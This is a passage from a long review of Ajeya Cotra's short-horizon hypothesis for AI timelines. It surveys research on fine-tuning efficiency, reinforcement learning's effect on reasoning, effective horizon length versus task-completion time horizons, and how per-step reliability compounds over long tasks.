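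In a board game, the search can be checked against exact rules and a clear winner. A business decision has neither, so a long chain of reasoning can go wrong without anyone noticing. If each step is right 99% of the time and nothing catches the mistakes, a chain of 100 steps is entirely correct only about 37% of the time. At 1,000 steps, the chance is about one in 23,000. The method also depends on steps that people can put into words, and many experts can't fully explain their own judgement.

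Skills learned on short tasks might carry over to longer ones. Cotra's example was arithmetic. A large enough network that practises adding and multiplying numbers of increasing length might eventually learn the actual rules, since these are the most natural way to get all the answers right. It could then handle numbers much longer than any it had practised on.

Arithmetic is a favourable case for short training tasks, because the rule for adding two digits is the same in the hundredth column as in the first. Running a company for ten years involves problems that don't come up in the first week, such as replacing an ageing product or living with the results of an early compromise. Training on short tasks doesn't directly teach a model to handle these problems. Cotra expected some transfer from short tasks to long ones but didn't claim to know how much.

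Short training tasks might be mostly enough for a long skill if the part that takes many steps is simple to learn. Cotra imagined a robot that gets a reward only if it moves left for 10,000 steps. Learning to control its many joints would be very hard, but the robot would get useful feedback on that quickly. Only learning to keep going left would require the full 10,000 steps, and there would be almost nothing to learn. If the robot needed a million one-step examples to learn to move and ten 10,000-step examples to learn where to go, the average horizon would be only about 1.1 steps.

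OpenAI's Dota system may be a real example of this. By Cotra's account, a typical game lasts about 20 minutes, but the system learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes. It was so good at close combat that mediocre strategy was enough to beat human players. Cotra was wary of concluding much from this, because nobody knows how to measure how much of a network is devoted to strategy, or whether the question makes sense.

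Cotra saw another hint in the human genome, which holds only about 750 megabytes. If that is all evolution had to learn over whole lifetimes, the difficult long-horizon part of intelligence may be quite small. But mice have genomes of about the same size. If developers only had to learn that much to produce a quick learner, Cotra's figures imply that a model able to pick up video games would have cost less than $3 million in 2020. Researchers had tried to build models that could learn complex new skills quickly, and none had succeeded. She took that as substantial evidence that the long-horizon part isn't so small, at least for the kinds of networks that people know how to train.

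Some valuable work comes in short episodes. A venture capitalist might spend a few days learning about a company, decide whether to invest and move on to the next one. A model could do that part of the job extremely well without being able to maintain a professional relationship for ten years. Cotra thought that parts of law, medicine, consulting and computer security had a similar structure. Models that took over those parts could be very valuable alongside people, even if they couldn't replace those people.

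Short training tasks may leave out the parts of a job that matter most. A lawyer who writes excellent advice on each separate question still has to notice when this month's advice undermines a strategy the client chose last year. Short tasks also don't guarantee quick feedback. Booking a trip takes a few minutes, and in 2020 Cotra listed this kind of work among the tasks that short-horizon models could probably do. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discuss his idea that travel-booking agents and self-driving cars have to encounter failures in real conditions before they can learn from them. Developers have to wait for those failures to happen, and customers may not want to be affected by them.

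A developer doesn't have to run the model while the consequences of its actions play out. For example, an investor acts for a few days, and then the investment succeeds or fails over several years. If simulating the rest of the world during those years takes much less computing than running a large network, the long wait might add little to the computing bill.

This saves computation, but it saves time only if the simulation is accurate. Nobody can simulate a start-up's next five years in enough detail to tell a slightly better investor from a slightly worse one. With real companies, the developer has to wait five years, and luck affects each result so much that it would take a great many investments to see a small difference in skill.

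The six methods can work together. A developer might begin with jobs that normally take days, train mostly on five-minute pieces of them, add a few day-long examples, and use expert ratings to correct whatever the model still gets wrong. People could do the parts the model never learns. Cotra expected all this to require a lot of infrastructure and practical experience, so she thought reducing the effective horizon to a few minutes was more plausible for 2030 or 2040 than for 2020.

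### Why Cotra moved towards short horizons

Cotra gave more weight to short horizons in 2022 mainly because she had lowered her bar for a transformative model. She originally pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. But a model that automated only AI research could greatly speed up that research, which would then produce the models that automate the rest of science.

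Her example was a field that would need ten more years to build an AI scientist. If AI developers made the field ten times faster, the same work would take about one year. A model that automates a single field can probably also be smaller than one that automates every field.

AI development is also unusually well suited to short training tasks. Programmers have published an enormous amount of code, and companies hold more privately. Developers can record engineers' keystrokes, design courses of programming exercises, or use smaller models to generate more examples. Code, unlike a biology paper, shows much of the reasoning that went into it. Programmers can also write and test individual functions and files separately, and can find out within seconds whether they work.

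Cotra thought that with so much practice available, a model might become an excellent AI engineer without learning to pick up unfamiliar skills quickly. It could also make progress by trying many small changes to a network's design or training algorithm. Trial and error of this kind is much harder in a field like biology.

Redwood Research's more recent *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* covers software engineering ("SWE") tasks that are easy to check and don't require many new ideas. It predicts that by the end of 2026, models will complete half of such tasks even when the work would take a person years or decades, but will reach 90% reliability only on tasks that would take hours or days. If that is roughly right, quick checking can help models become very capable at programming, though the forecast gives little evidence about jobs where checking is slow.

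Cotra no longer thought that the first transformative models would need human-like learning, but she still expected such learning to be difficult. She wrote that she had seen little evidence in the previous two years that long skills were cheap to train. Her revised view therefore offers only limited support for the idea that a generic model can be cheaply fine-tuned into any valuable job. One job, AI research, may be learnable from short tasks, and models that do it could then discover how to train for the others.

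### Is AI research limited by labour or by computing?

This route depends on additional researchers making AI research much faster. A commenter on Cotra's update objected that computing power is often the tighter limit. Cotra had mentioned surprisingly rapid progress on several standard tests, and the commenter pointed out that most of the surprise came from two of them, a collection of mathematics problems called MATH and a broad knowledge test called MMLU. Google's Minerva set the MATH record by combining a very large existing model with known techniques. Chinchilla set the MMLU record with the same basic design and computing budget as Gopher. Both results depended much more on computing power than on original ideas, so faster researchers might not have helped much.

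The commenter accepted that labour limits some work, including chip design and the specialised software for very large training runs. But companies keep much of that software private, so a model has less of it to learn from. Programming data may therefore be scarcest in the part of AI development where extra labour would help most.

Researchers at AI companies have expressed similar doubts. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (Forethought, 2025) reports interviews with five of them about an imaginary company that replaces each employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which increases the labour going into AI research 900-fold. The interviews suggested that computing power for experiments would probably still be a bottleneck, because finding better algorithms often means running tests that need a lot of it.

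How much a shortage of computing would slow progress depends on how easily labour can replace it. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is below 1, adding more of one input eventually stops helping unless the other grows too. Epoch AI, quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, noted an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. It argued that if the value for AI research were similar, an acceleration driven by software alone would not last.

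Under the standard formula for combining two inputs, if labour and computing start out equally important and the elasticity is about 0.7, a 900-fold increase in labour makes research a little less than five times as fast. Even unlimited labour would make it less than six times as fast, so the tenfold acceleration in Cotra's example would require more computing. But if labour starts with 70% of the weight, the same increase makes research about 14 times as fast.

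Epoch AI acknowledged that nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, and evidence from factories may not apply to laboratories. More researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, or learn more from small models before training large ones. The objection means a good AI programmer shouldn't automatically count as a transformative model, but it doesn't rule out a large acceleration.

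Another commenter doubted that AI researchers of this kind would get as far as automating science. Small changes to existing designs might produce some quick improvements and then stop helping. Further progress might require a learning algorithm much more efficient than gradient descent, and there is no obvious list of candidates to search. If so, the long-horizon problem would return at the next stage.

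### The early disagreement

Some of the people who influenced Cotra already expected transformative AI to need less computing than she did. She credited Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, and Daniel Kokotajlo with helping her see what short-horizon training might look like. She also credited discussions with Shulman and Paul Christiano about the lower bar for a transformative model. Shulman had also pointed out that her forecasts treated progress as a fixed trend. Progress could speed up well before anyone trained a transformative model, because useful AI products would attract more investment and AI systems might do some of the research themselves.

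A reader's review posted under *Draft report on AI timelines* praised Cotra's framework as the best available, but argued that her estimates of the computing required should be substantially lower. The reviewer thought the framework could work even if computing wasn't the main obstacle. Someone who expected data to be scarcer than computing could enter a much higher computing requirement, then lower it over time as developers found better ways to collect data. Two people could therefore use the same framework and still disagree about the horizon.

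In the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo, who was then at OpenAI, gave a median of four years until AI could do 99% of existing fully remote jobs. Cotra's median was 13 years, and that of Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, was 40. These forecasts depend on many judgements besides the length of training tasks, so they don't show whether each person accepted the short-horizon hypothesis.

According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had thought that a model able to automate coding would need to complete 80% of tasks that take a person three years. The performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded him to reduce this to one year. This is a requirement for what the finished model can do, not for the effective horizon of its training. If a model trained only on much shorter tasks could do a year of programming, that would be evidence for the short-horizon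 hypothesis, at least for programming.

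## How much extra training does a generic model need to learn a new task?

Researchers have since quantified Cotra's "very little additional fine-tuning" by measuring how much training a trained model needs to learn one more task. Some count the examples it needs, some the parameters that have to change, and some the attempts it makes during training. These counts can differ greatly for the same experiment. A model that learns from a single example, for instance, may make more than a million attempts at it.

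### What pre-training is worth in task data

Five months after Cotra posted her draft, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, compared two ways of training a language model to predict code in the programming language Python. Some models started from scratch, while others of the same sizes had first trained on English text. For each pre-trained model, the researchers, who worked at OpenAI, estimated how much extra Python a model starting from scratch would have needed to do equally well. They called this amount the effective data transferred, and found that it followed a simple formula when Python was scarce:

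D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_T is the amount of data transferred and D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, both measured in characters. N is the number of parameters. For transfer from English to Python, the best fit was k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model with 40 million parameters on 300,000 characters of Python, or perhaps 10,000 lines. The formula estimates that the model's earlier training on English helps as much as about 140 million characters of Python would, roughly 470 times the amount the developer supplied. The researchers' direct measurement for this case was higher, about 1,000 times.

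This supports cheap fine-tuning less strongly than it seems to, because the data transferred grows slowly as fine-tuning data increases. With an exponent α of 0.18, doubling the fine-tuning data increases the data transferred by only 13%. To double the data transferred, the developer needs about 47 times as much Python. Pre-training therefore lets a model reach modest skill with very little task data, but each further improvement takes far more task data than the last.

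In this experiment, making the model ten times larger helped about as much as collecting 100 times more fine-tuning data. A developer pays for the larger network once but has to collect data separately for every job, so the short-horizon hypothesis depends on being able to substitute model size for data in this way.

Hernandez and colleagues also tried replacing half of the English with code in other programming languages. They extrapolated that, for a model the size of GPT-3 with almost no fine-tuning, pre-training on English alone would help as much as training on 370 million characters of Python, and pre-training on the mixture would help as much as 4.1 billion. They called this elevenfold gain modest and concluded that Python itself was much better training than other programming languages. If even closely related training is a poor substitute for direct experience, a model may need a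 lot of direct experience to learn a job unlike anything in its pre-training data.

When Python data was plentiful, small pre-trained models did worse than small models trained only on Python, and extra data didn't close the gap. The researchers called this "ossification" and thought larger models might not have this problem.

The researchers tested only one pair of subjects, and in both stages they trained the model to predict the next piece of text. The formula therefore describes how well knowledge carries over from one subject to another at a horizon of about one second. It doesn't cover the move from short tasks to long ones, and they warned that it might not apply to reinforcement learning.

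They also left open how far more pre-training data could replace task data. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) addresses that question with the "transfer gap", the most that pre-training could help with a particular task if pre-training data were unlimited. The model would have to learn whatever it still lacked at that point from task data. For the short-horizon hypothesis to hold across the economy, that remainder would have to be small for nearly every valuable job, and nobody has measured it for more than a few kinds of data.

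There is also no general law for fine-tuning. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes several factors that matter at once, including model size, the amount of data and the number of parameters that training may change. Even the number of examples is an imprecise measure of data, because some datasets in that work contained about 20 times as many tokens as others with the same number of examples. The closest earlier law, from 2024, again showed that a larger model helps much more than extra examples do. *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale* (2026) gives a mathematical condition under which larger pre-trained models need fewer examples. It offers no training method that guarantees the condition, so the proof explains the pattern but doesn't show that it will continue.

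### Changing a small part of the network

Fine-tuning originally meant adjusting every parameter. In 2021, Edward Hu and colleagues introduced low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original network and trains a small add-on called an adapter. A neural network stores most of its parameters in large tables, and a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns holds 16 million numbers. At rank 1, its smallest form, LoRA trains one number for each row and one for each column, or 8,000 in all. The change to any entry in the table is its row's number times its column's number. Higher ranks train more numbers for each row and column and add up their products, which allows more complicated changes.

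Researchers disagreed about how much performance this shortcut sacrifices. *LoRA Without Regret*, published in September 2025, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models. It came from Thinking Machines, a company that wants to make fine-tuning widely accessible. The company tried ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best training settings for each. LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning when the models learned from small or medium-sized sets of worked examples. With more data, the low-rank adapters ran out of capacity and learned more slowly.

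In reinforcement learning, even a rank 1 adapter, with 3 million parameters, reached the same accuracy as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a collection of math word problems for schoolchildren, and MATH, a harder collection. The company had expected this result because a single right-or-wrong score at the end of an attempt gives the network very little information to store.

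Although LoRA changes fewer than one parameter in 2,500, it still uses slightly more than two-thirds as much computation as full fine-tuning. For each table of parameters, full fine-tuning takes three calculations of about equal size: running the input through the table, passing the error back, and working out how to change the table. LoRA avoids most of the third. The larger savings are in memory and in deployment. Full fine-tuning typically takes about ten times as much hardware as running the model, whereas LoRA takes only a little more than running it. One server can also hold a single generic model together with adapters for many different jobs. This is close to the arrangement that the short-horizon hypothesis describes, though an adapter is useful only if training it produces the right skill.

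Other work suggests that the two methods aren't fully interchangeable. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that the methods change a network's parameters in structurally different ways. Tastan, in *LoFT*, found a performance gap between standard adapters and full fine-tuning, and proposed a method that narrows it. The disagreement is about the last few points of performance and has little bearing on whether adaptation takes a thousandth of the compute used in pre-training or half of it.

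### Learning from one example

In 2023, researchers at Meta and several universities created LIMA by fine-tuning a model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 carefully chosen questions and answers. In 43% of comparisons, human judges considered LIMA's answer at least as good as that of GPT-4, then the leading model. The researchers argued that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge in pre-training and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it how to present that knowledge to users.

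Two years later, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of examples to one in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They started with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics. The model attempted the same problem repeatedly, and a program scored each final answer as right or wrong. The model's score on MATH500, a test of 500 problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems produced the same score.

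The researchers repeated the experiment on other models. The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests.

| Model | Before training | After training on 1 problem | After training on 1,209 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6% | 35.7% | 35.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% |

The Llama model improved by less than two points. It also gained little from the larger collection, so a shortage of examples was probably not the cause. More likely, the training brought out abilities that the Qwen models already had and the Llama model lacked.

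One of the most effective problems is to find the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a sail. The original model could usually do every step except the last, finding the cube root of 2,048. The answer used for scoring was slightly wrong, at 12.8 instead of 12.7. The model probably didn't learn much mathematics from this.

Wang and colleagues attributed a large part of the gain to better formatting, whether they trained the model on one problem or on the full collection. The original model often gave its answer in the wrong form or gave none at all. When the researchers rewarded it only for varied output, without checking any answers, its MATH500 score still rose by 27 points. However, some problems, including the one about the sail, produced a clear improvement beyond better formatting.

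The training was also much longer than "one example" suggests. Each step involved 1,024 attempts, and the best result with the sail problem came after 1,860 steps, or about 1.9 million attempts. Even so, the whole run would take less than a thousandth of the computation needed to pre-train the same model on 10 trillion tokens. If every attempt had reached the limit of 3,072 tokens, the model would have written about 6 billion tokens, and writing a token and then training on it takes only about a third more computation than training on it alone.

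*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem also improved models' reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology. An artificial problem that combined several subjects worked better than any natural one. These gains are on test questions, where careful reasoning and a clear answer help in any subject.

### Thirteen parameters

The number of parameters that have to change can be just as small. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) developed TinyLoRA in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They fixed a few directions in which the network could change, chosen partly at random, and trained only how far it moved in each, rather than training an adapter's numbers separately. The same few trained numbers controlled the changes throughout the network.

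Morris and colleagues applied this to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning on the 7,500 problems in GSM8K. Training just 13 parameters, which take up 26 bytes, raised the model's accuracy from 76% to 91%. Training 120 raised it to 95%. Fine-tuning on worked solutions instead raised accuracy to only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. They suggest that a model learning from worked solutions has to absorb every detail, relevant or not, whereas a score on its own attempts shows directly which features matter.

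The starting score depends a lot on how the test is run. In a second set of results in the same work, which takes its baseline scores from another group, the model already gets 88.2% on GSM8K before the extra training. Training 13 parameters on harder problems raises this to 91.8%, a gain of 3.6 points. The gain is larger on six more difficult tests, where the average rises from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all the parameters raises that average to 55.2%.

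Tiny changes helped another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Math, much less than full fine-tuning did on the hardest test, the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. The model scored 13.3% before training, 20% after training 196 parameters and 40% after full fine-tuning. The exam has only 30 questions, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that harder skills may take larger changes.

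Larger models in the same family needed fewer trainable parameters to get close to their best performance. Morris and colleagues speculate that models with trillions of parameters could learn many tasks by changing only a handful. They also found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trainable parameters as Llama models, and noted that Qwen's pre-training data may have included similar problems. They suggest that a small number was enough because the knowledge was already in the network and only the style had to change, for example to longer solutions.

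### Does the training add ability or bring it out?

If changing 13 numbers is enough to teach a model to solve a problem, the model could presumably almost solve it before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this idea by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. A model that succeeds in 1% of its attempts will usually fail if it gets only one, but with 256 attempts it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

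The researchers compared models from before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The tuned models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, with 128 attempts per problem, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its tuned version did. The original models could also solve nearly all the problems that the tuned models could.

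Lucky guesses could have produced the same pattern, so Yue and colleagues read the original model's solutions to 25 GSM8K problems that it rarely got right. For 24 of them, at least one solution had valid reasoning. The results were similar for programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a smaller check of the same kind, on 29 GSM8K problems that a Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts, the original model solved all 29. Longer training did add some reasoning ability in a separate run, where accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% under a scoring rule that ignored formatting.

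In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for the exact places where a tuned model does better than the original. They had an original Qwen model with 4 billion parameters generate solutions to 120 AIME problems, and used the tuned version's most likely next token wherever it differed from the original's. This replaced only about 4% of the tokens but raised accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the tuned model's 19.3%. Just making the original model begin with "Alright", as the tuned model usually did, recovered about a third of the gain.

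Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules didn't reproduce the effect of the remaining choices, and neither did making the original model favour its own most likely solutions. So the tuned model had learned something useful about how to proceed at a few important points, even though the original model could do most of the writing.

The combined system also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the tuned model alone. This fits the finding by Yue and colleagues that reinforcement learning can make a model more reliable while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. In one of their runs, the model's accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it could solve within 256 attempts fell.

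Yue and colleagues found a different result with a Qwen model trained on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much more capable model. It solved more problems than the original Qwen model at every number of attempts they tried. They left open whether reinforcement learning would add new abilities if developers used much more of it, or let models interact with an environment over many turns.

### Teaching a model something it could not do

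Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, replied that earlier training runs had been too short. After prolonged reinforcement learning, their model found solutions that the original did not reach even with a very large number of attempts. But NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that after thousands of training steps, progress slowed and performance sometimes got worse. The company's researchers then tried using more attempts at each problem.

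Results like these are hard to interpret when a model has trained on a broad mixture of problems, because some may resemble its pre-training data. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using a new programming language based on *Manufactoria*, an old computer game in which players design factories that sort robots by the coloured patterns on their tapes. Neither the language nor the particular puzzles existed when developers trained the model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen. On one family of puzzles, the original model solved none in 128 attempts.

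Ordinary reinforcement learning failed completely because it learns by comparing better attempts with worse ones, and every attempt scored zero. The researchers therefore began by giving partial credit for each test that a program passed. This helped at first, but progress soon stopped with almost no complete solutions. They then switched to rewarding only programs that passed every test. For about 450 more training steps, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded. Then the model suddenly found a strategy that worked, and it eventually solved all 100 test puzzles after training on 742 others.

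This is the clearest evidence here that reinforcement learning can teach a skill the original model lacked for practical purposes. A model that fails 128 times might still succeed once in a million attempts, but that success rate would be too low to do a job. In related experiments with a simulation of bouncing balls, the trained models could handle harder versions of familiar problems and combine skills they had learned separately, but they remained weak on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

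A stronger model can also help a model learn a new task by acting as its teacher. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that identifies problems at or beyond the limit of what a model can solve, provides guidance from a teacher, and then uses reinforcement learning to make the new skill reliable. Models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families all improved, whether they had one attempt at each problem or 256. But the method requires a teacher that can already do the task.

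Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the two sides have been studying models in different situations. If a model sometimes produces a complete solution, reinforcement learning can make that solution more common, which Qu calls amplification. If the model can carry out each step but almost never puts them together, the problem is composition. If it can't carry out the steps, it has to acquire them, and reinforcement learning alone is unlikely to help.

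Qu tested the middle situation on three small language models with artificial tasks. Some models could perform every step reliably but didn't improve with reward-based training, because they never produced a complete solution to reward. After the models were given a modest number of worked examples that combined the steps, the same kind of training produced large gains.

Experiments that control the entire training process support the same conclusion. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), reinforcement learning added new abilities only when the training tasks were difficult but still within the model's reach. To apply a skill in an unfamiliar context, the model needed at least a little exposure to that context during pre-training. With the same total computation, adding an intermediate stage of training on more relevant material before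 reinforcement learning improved results on the hardest unfamiliar tasks by 10.8% over reinforcement learning alone.

### What the dispute means for the short-horizon hypothesis

For skills that the pre-training data covers, the hypothesis predicts the finding that fine-tuning mostly brings out existing ability. If a generic model learned nearly everything it needs during pre-training, later training should have little to add. The finding is a problem for the hypothesis when the data doesn't cover a skill. On this view, cheap fine-tuning can make the model do reliably what it already does rarely, but the model couldn't learn a job that it never does correctly until somebody paid for new data.

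If reinforcement learning can add abilities, models could learn many more jobs, but the training wouldn't necessarily be short or cheap. Sun and colleagues used 768 attempts in each training step, so their model made roughly 350,000 attempts during the long period before its breakthrough. This was practical because a computer could run and check each puzzle program quickly. The same number of attempts at a month-long project would take nearly 29,000 subjective years.

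Whether training adds ability or brings out what the model already had also depends on the size of the task. If a job has 20 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the job about once in a million attempts. If training raises its reliability on each step to 95%, it will complete the job 36% of the time. The model has learned no new steps, but an employer would reasonably say it can now do something it couldn't do before. Small improvements in reliability may therefore be worth much more than results on single mathematics problems suggest, if errors in different steps are independent and the model knows how to combine the steps.

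### Mathematics, code and other work

Mathematics is an unusually favourable subject for these experiments. A program can check answers instantly, the problems are short enough for a model to attempt them millions of times, and pre-training data contains a lot of similar material. Code has similar advantages. Thinking Machines chose a Llama model for its main tests of reinforcement learning because Qwen's developers were known to have included data that improves mathematical performance, which makes it harder to tell what a model learns later. Morris and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to science or creative writing.

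Most of the models in these experiments have fewer than 10 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems of 2026. Judging by the measurements so far, larger models should need less extra data and smaller changes. But a larger model trained on the same kind of text may still have learned very little about work that people seldom write down.

Fine-tuning can also damage abilities that a model already has. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, the same measured change in a network was associated with higher scores on the trained task and lower scores on a general test of following instructions. Morris and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on worked examples, and that low-rank adapters help preserve the original model's knowledge. A company with one adapter per job can manage forgetting, because removing the adapter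 restores the original model. Forgetting would be a more serious problem for a single model that had to learn one occupation after another.

Baseten (2025), a company that runs AI models for other businesses, ran one of the few direct tests on ordinary work. It fine-tuned a model to write up medical consultations as a clinical scribe. Adapters of rank 8 and above did as well as full fine-tuning with up to 30,000 examples, while those of rank 1 and rank 4 fell behind at 30,000. This is a vendor's own test of one task, and it compares two fine-tuning methods without showing how well either resulting model does the job.

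At about 6,000 tokens per example, the largest of these datasets has around 180 million tokens. That is less than 1/50,000 of a 10-trillion-token pre-training run, so the computation is trivial by comparison. Getting the examples may be much harder. A large hospital system can probably supply records of 30,000 consultations, each lasting minutes, but a construction company that wanted to train a model to manage projects would have far fewer than 30,000 finished projects.

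## Do longer tasks cost more to learn?

Cotra's cost formula multiplies the cost of training by the length of the task, so a construction project that lasts months would be far more expensive to learn than a medical consultation that lasts minutes. Long jobs can be cheap to learn, as the short-horizon hypothesis claims, only if a model can learn them mainly from short training tasks. Models seem to do this to a considerable extent for software work that is easy to check, but there is much less sign of it in work that depends on judgement.

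### Two meanings of "horizon"

In recent discussions of AI, "horizon" usually means something different from what Cotra meant. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses "time horizon" to mean the length of task a finished model can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time it takes a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take such a person two hours, though the model typically works several times faster.

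Effective horizon length describes how a network is trained. A developer could train a network only to predict the next word, with an effective horizon of one subjective second, and then find that it can write a program that would take a programmer an hour. Its time horizon would be 3,600 times its effective horizon length. The short-horizon hypothesis predicts gaps like this and much larger ones. If the rival view is right, models should struggle with tasks much longer than those they were trained on.

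In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's report in Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander treats Cotra's horizons and METR's task lengths as the same quantity. He describes her as estimating the computation needed for AI that can plan over seconds, weeks or years. METR's results show that models can already do most tasks that take people seconds, so he concludes that the "seconds" estimate is "ruled out".

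Cotra's short horizon refers to a short wait for feedback during training, which doesn't limit the length of task the finished model can do. To rule out her estimate, a developer would have to train a brain-sized network on short tasks with around 10³¹ FLOP and find that it wasn't transformative, and nobody has trained a model with close to that much compute. METR's results somewhat support the hypothesis, because models that learned largely by predicting the next word can now do tasks that take people hours.

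The two horizons may still be connected. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* uses Cotra's definition to explain why models struggled with long tasks when their time horizons were an hour or less. It guesses that training was perhaps 90% next-word prediction, 9% simple coding problems and short essays, and 1% everything else, because developers can easily grade short tasks and run enormous numbers of them. People, by contrast, have practised tasks of many lengths by adulthood. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much practice on long tasks a model would need to overcome the weakness.

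### An experiment with handwritten digits

Cotra told Filan that nobody had studied effective horizon length directly. Two years later, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) did so in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, using one of the simplest tasks in machine learning. They showed a small network a series of handwritten digits and gave it a reward of 1 for each correct label and 0 for each wrong one.

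Each label affected only its own reward. To lengthen the horizon artificially, the researchers made the training algorithm share the credit for each reward with earlier labels. At a horizon of 1, only the latest label got credit. At 256, the longest they tried, some of the credit went to unrelated labels from more than a hundred digits earlier, which made it harder to learn which label had earned the reward.

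The researchers counted how many digits a network had to see before it labelled 99% of them correctly. Their theory predicted a straight line that doesn't start at zero:

digits needed = a + b × h

Here h is the horizon, a is roughly the number of examples needed to learn the task with immediate feedback, and b is the number added by each further step of delay. Misdirected credit adds noise to every adjustment of the network, and the noise grows with h. The algorithm needs twice as many examples to average out twice as much noise. The results followed the line closely, though less so at short horizons and for larger networks. At the shortest horizons, a longer delay reduced the number of examples needed, and the researchers suspected that poorly chosen training settings were the cause.

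Cotra's formula is the special case in which a is zero. Suppose instead that a task takes a million examples to learn with immediate feedback, plus another thousand for each step of delay. A delay of ten steps then adds only 1% to the number of examples needed, and a delay of a thousand steps doubles it. At a million steps, the number is about a thousand times as high, and from there it rises almost exactly in proportion to the delay. Hilton and colleagues thought their result supported Cotra's analysis, but didn't know whether a is ever small enough to ignore in realistic tasks.

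The experiment also leaves out most features of real long tasks. In a real project, early choices determine the later problems, and a beginner may never get far enough to receive useful feedback. The digits were independent of one another, so the task required no exploration or planning. On the other hand, the network couldn't learn a skill on short tasks and then use it on longer ones.

The experiment's most important limitation for the short-horizon hypothesis is that every network started from scratch. Pre-training might reduce a, b or both, but the experiment didn't measure by how much. Hilton and colleagues expected it to help. They also trained networks on a one-against-one version of the game Dota 2, and crudely estimated that the networks needed 100 to 1,000 times as much practice as a person would to reach the same level. They expected a smaller gap for models that had already learned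 useful concepts.

OpenAI trained its earlier Dota system with a two-minute horizon, though games lasted twenty minutes, which suggests that a task's length can overstate its effective horizon. In Cotra's formula, the shorter horizon cuts the computation by nine-tenths. Hilton and colleagues speculate that the effective horizon depends on how long the reward takes to arrive for the skill a model is currently learning. A beginner at Dota first learns to aim and dodge, which brings rewards almost immediately, and only later learns skills with slower results. If so, the horizon set in the training algorithm is only an upper limit.

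This would also make it wasteful to use full-length practice from the start. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) cites the digit experiment to support adapting the length of training attempts to the model's competence. However, a tenfold saving in a game is far smaller than the short-horizon hypothesis needs, since a year is more than 260,000 times as long as two minutes.

### How short skills add up to long tasks

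A model can get better at long tasks without practising them if it gets more reliable at the steps. Suppose it performs each step correctly with probability p, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. It then completes n steps with probability pⁿ. The number of steps it completes half the time is

n = ln 0.5 / ln p

At 99% accuracy per step, the task length with a 50% success rate is ln(0.5) / ln(0.99) = −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. At 99.9%, it is about 693 steps. Replacing 0.5 with another success rate gives the task length for that rate.

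| Accuracy per step | Steps completed 50% of the time | 80% of the time | 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

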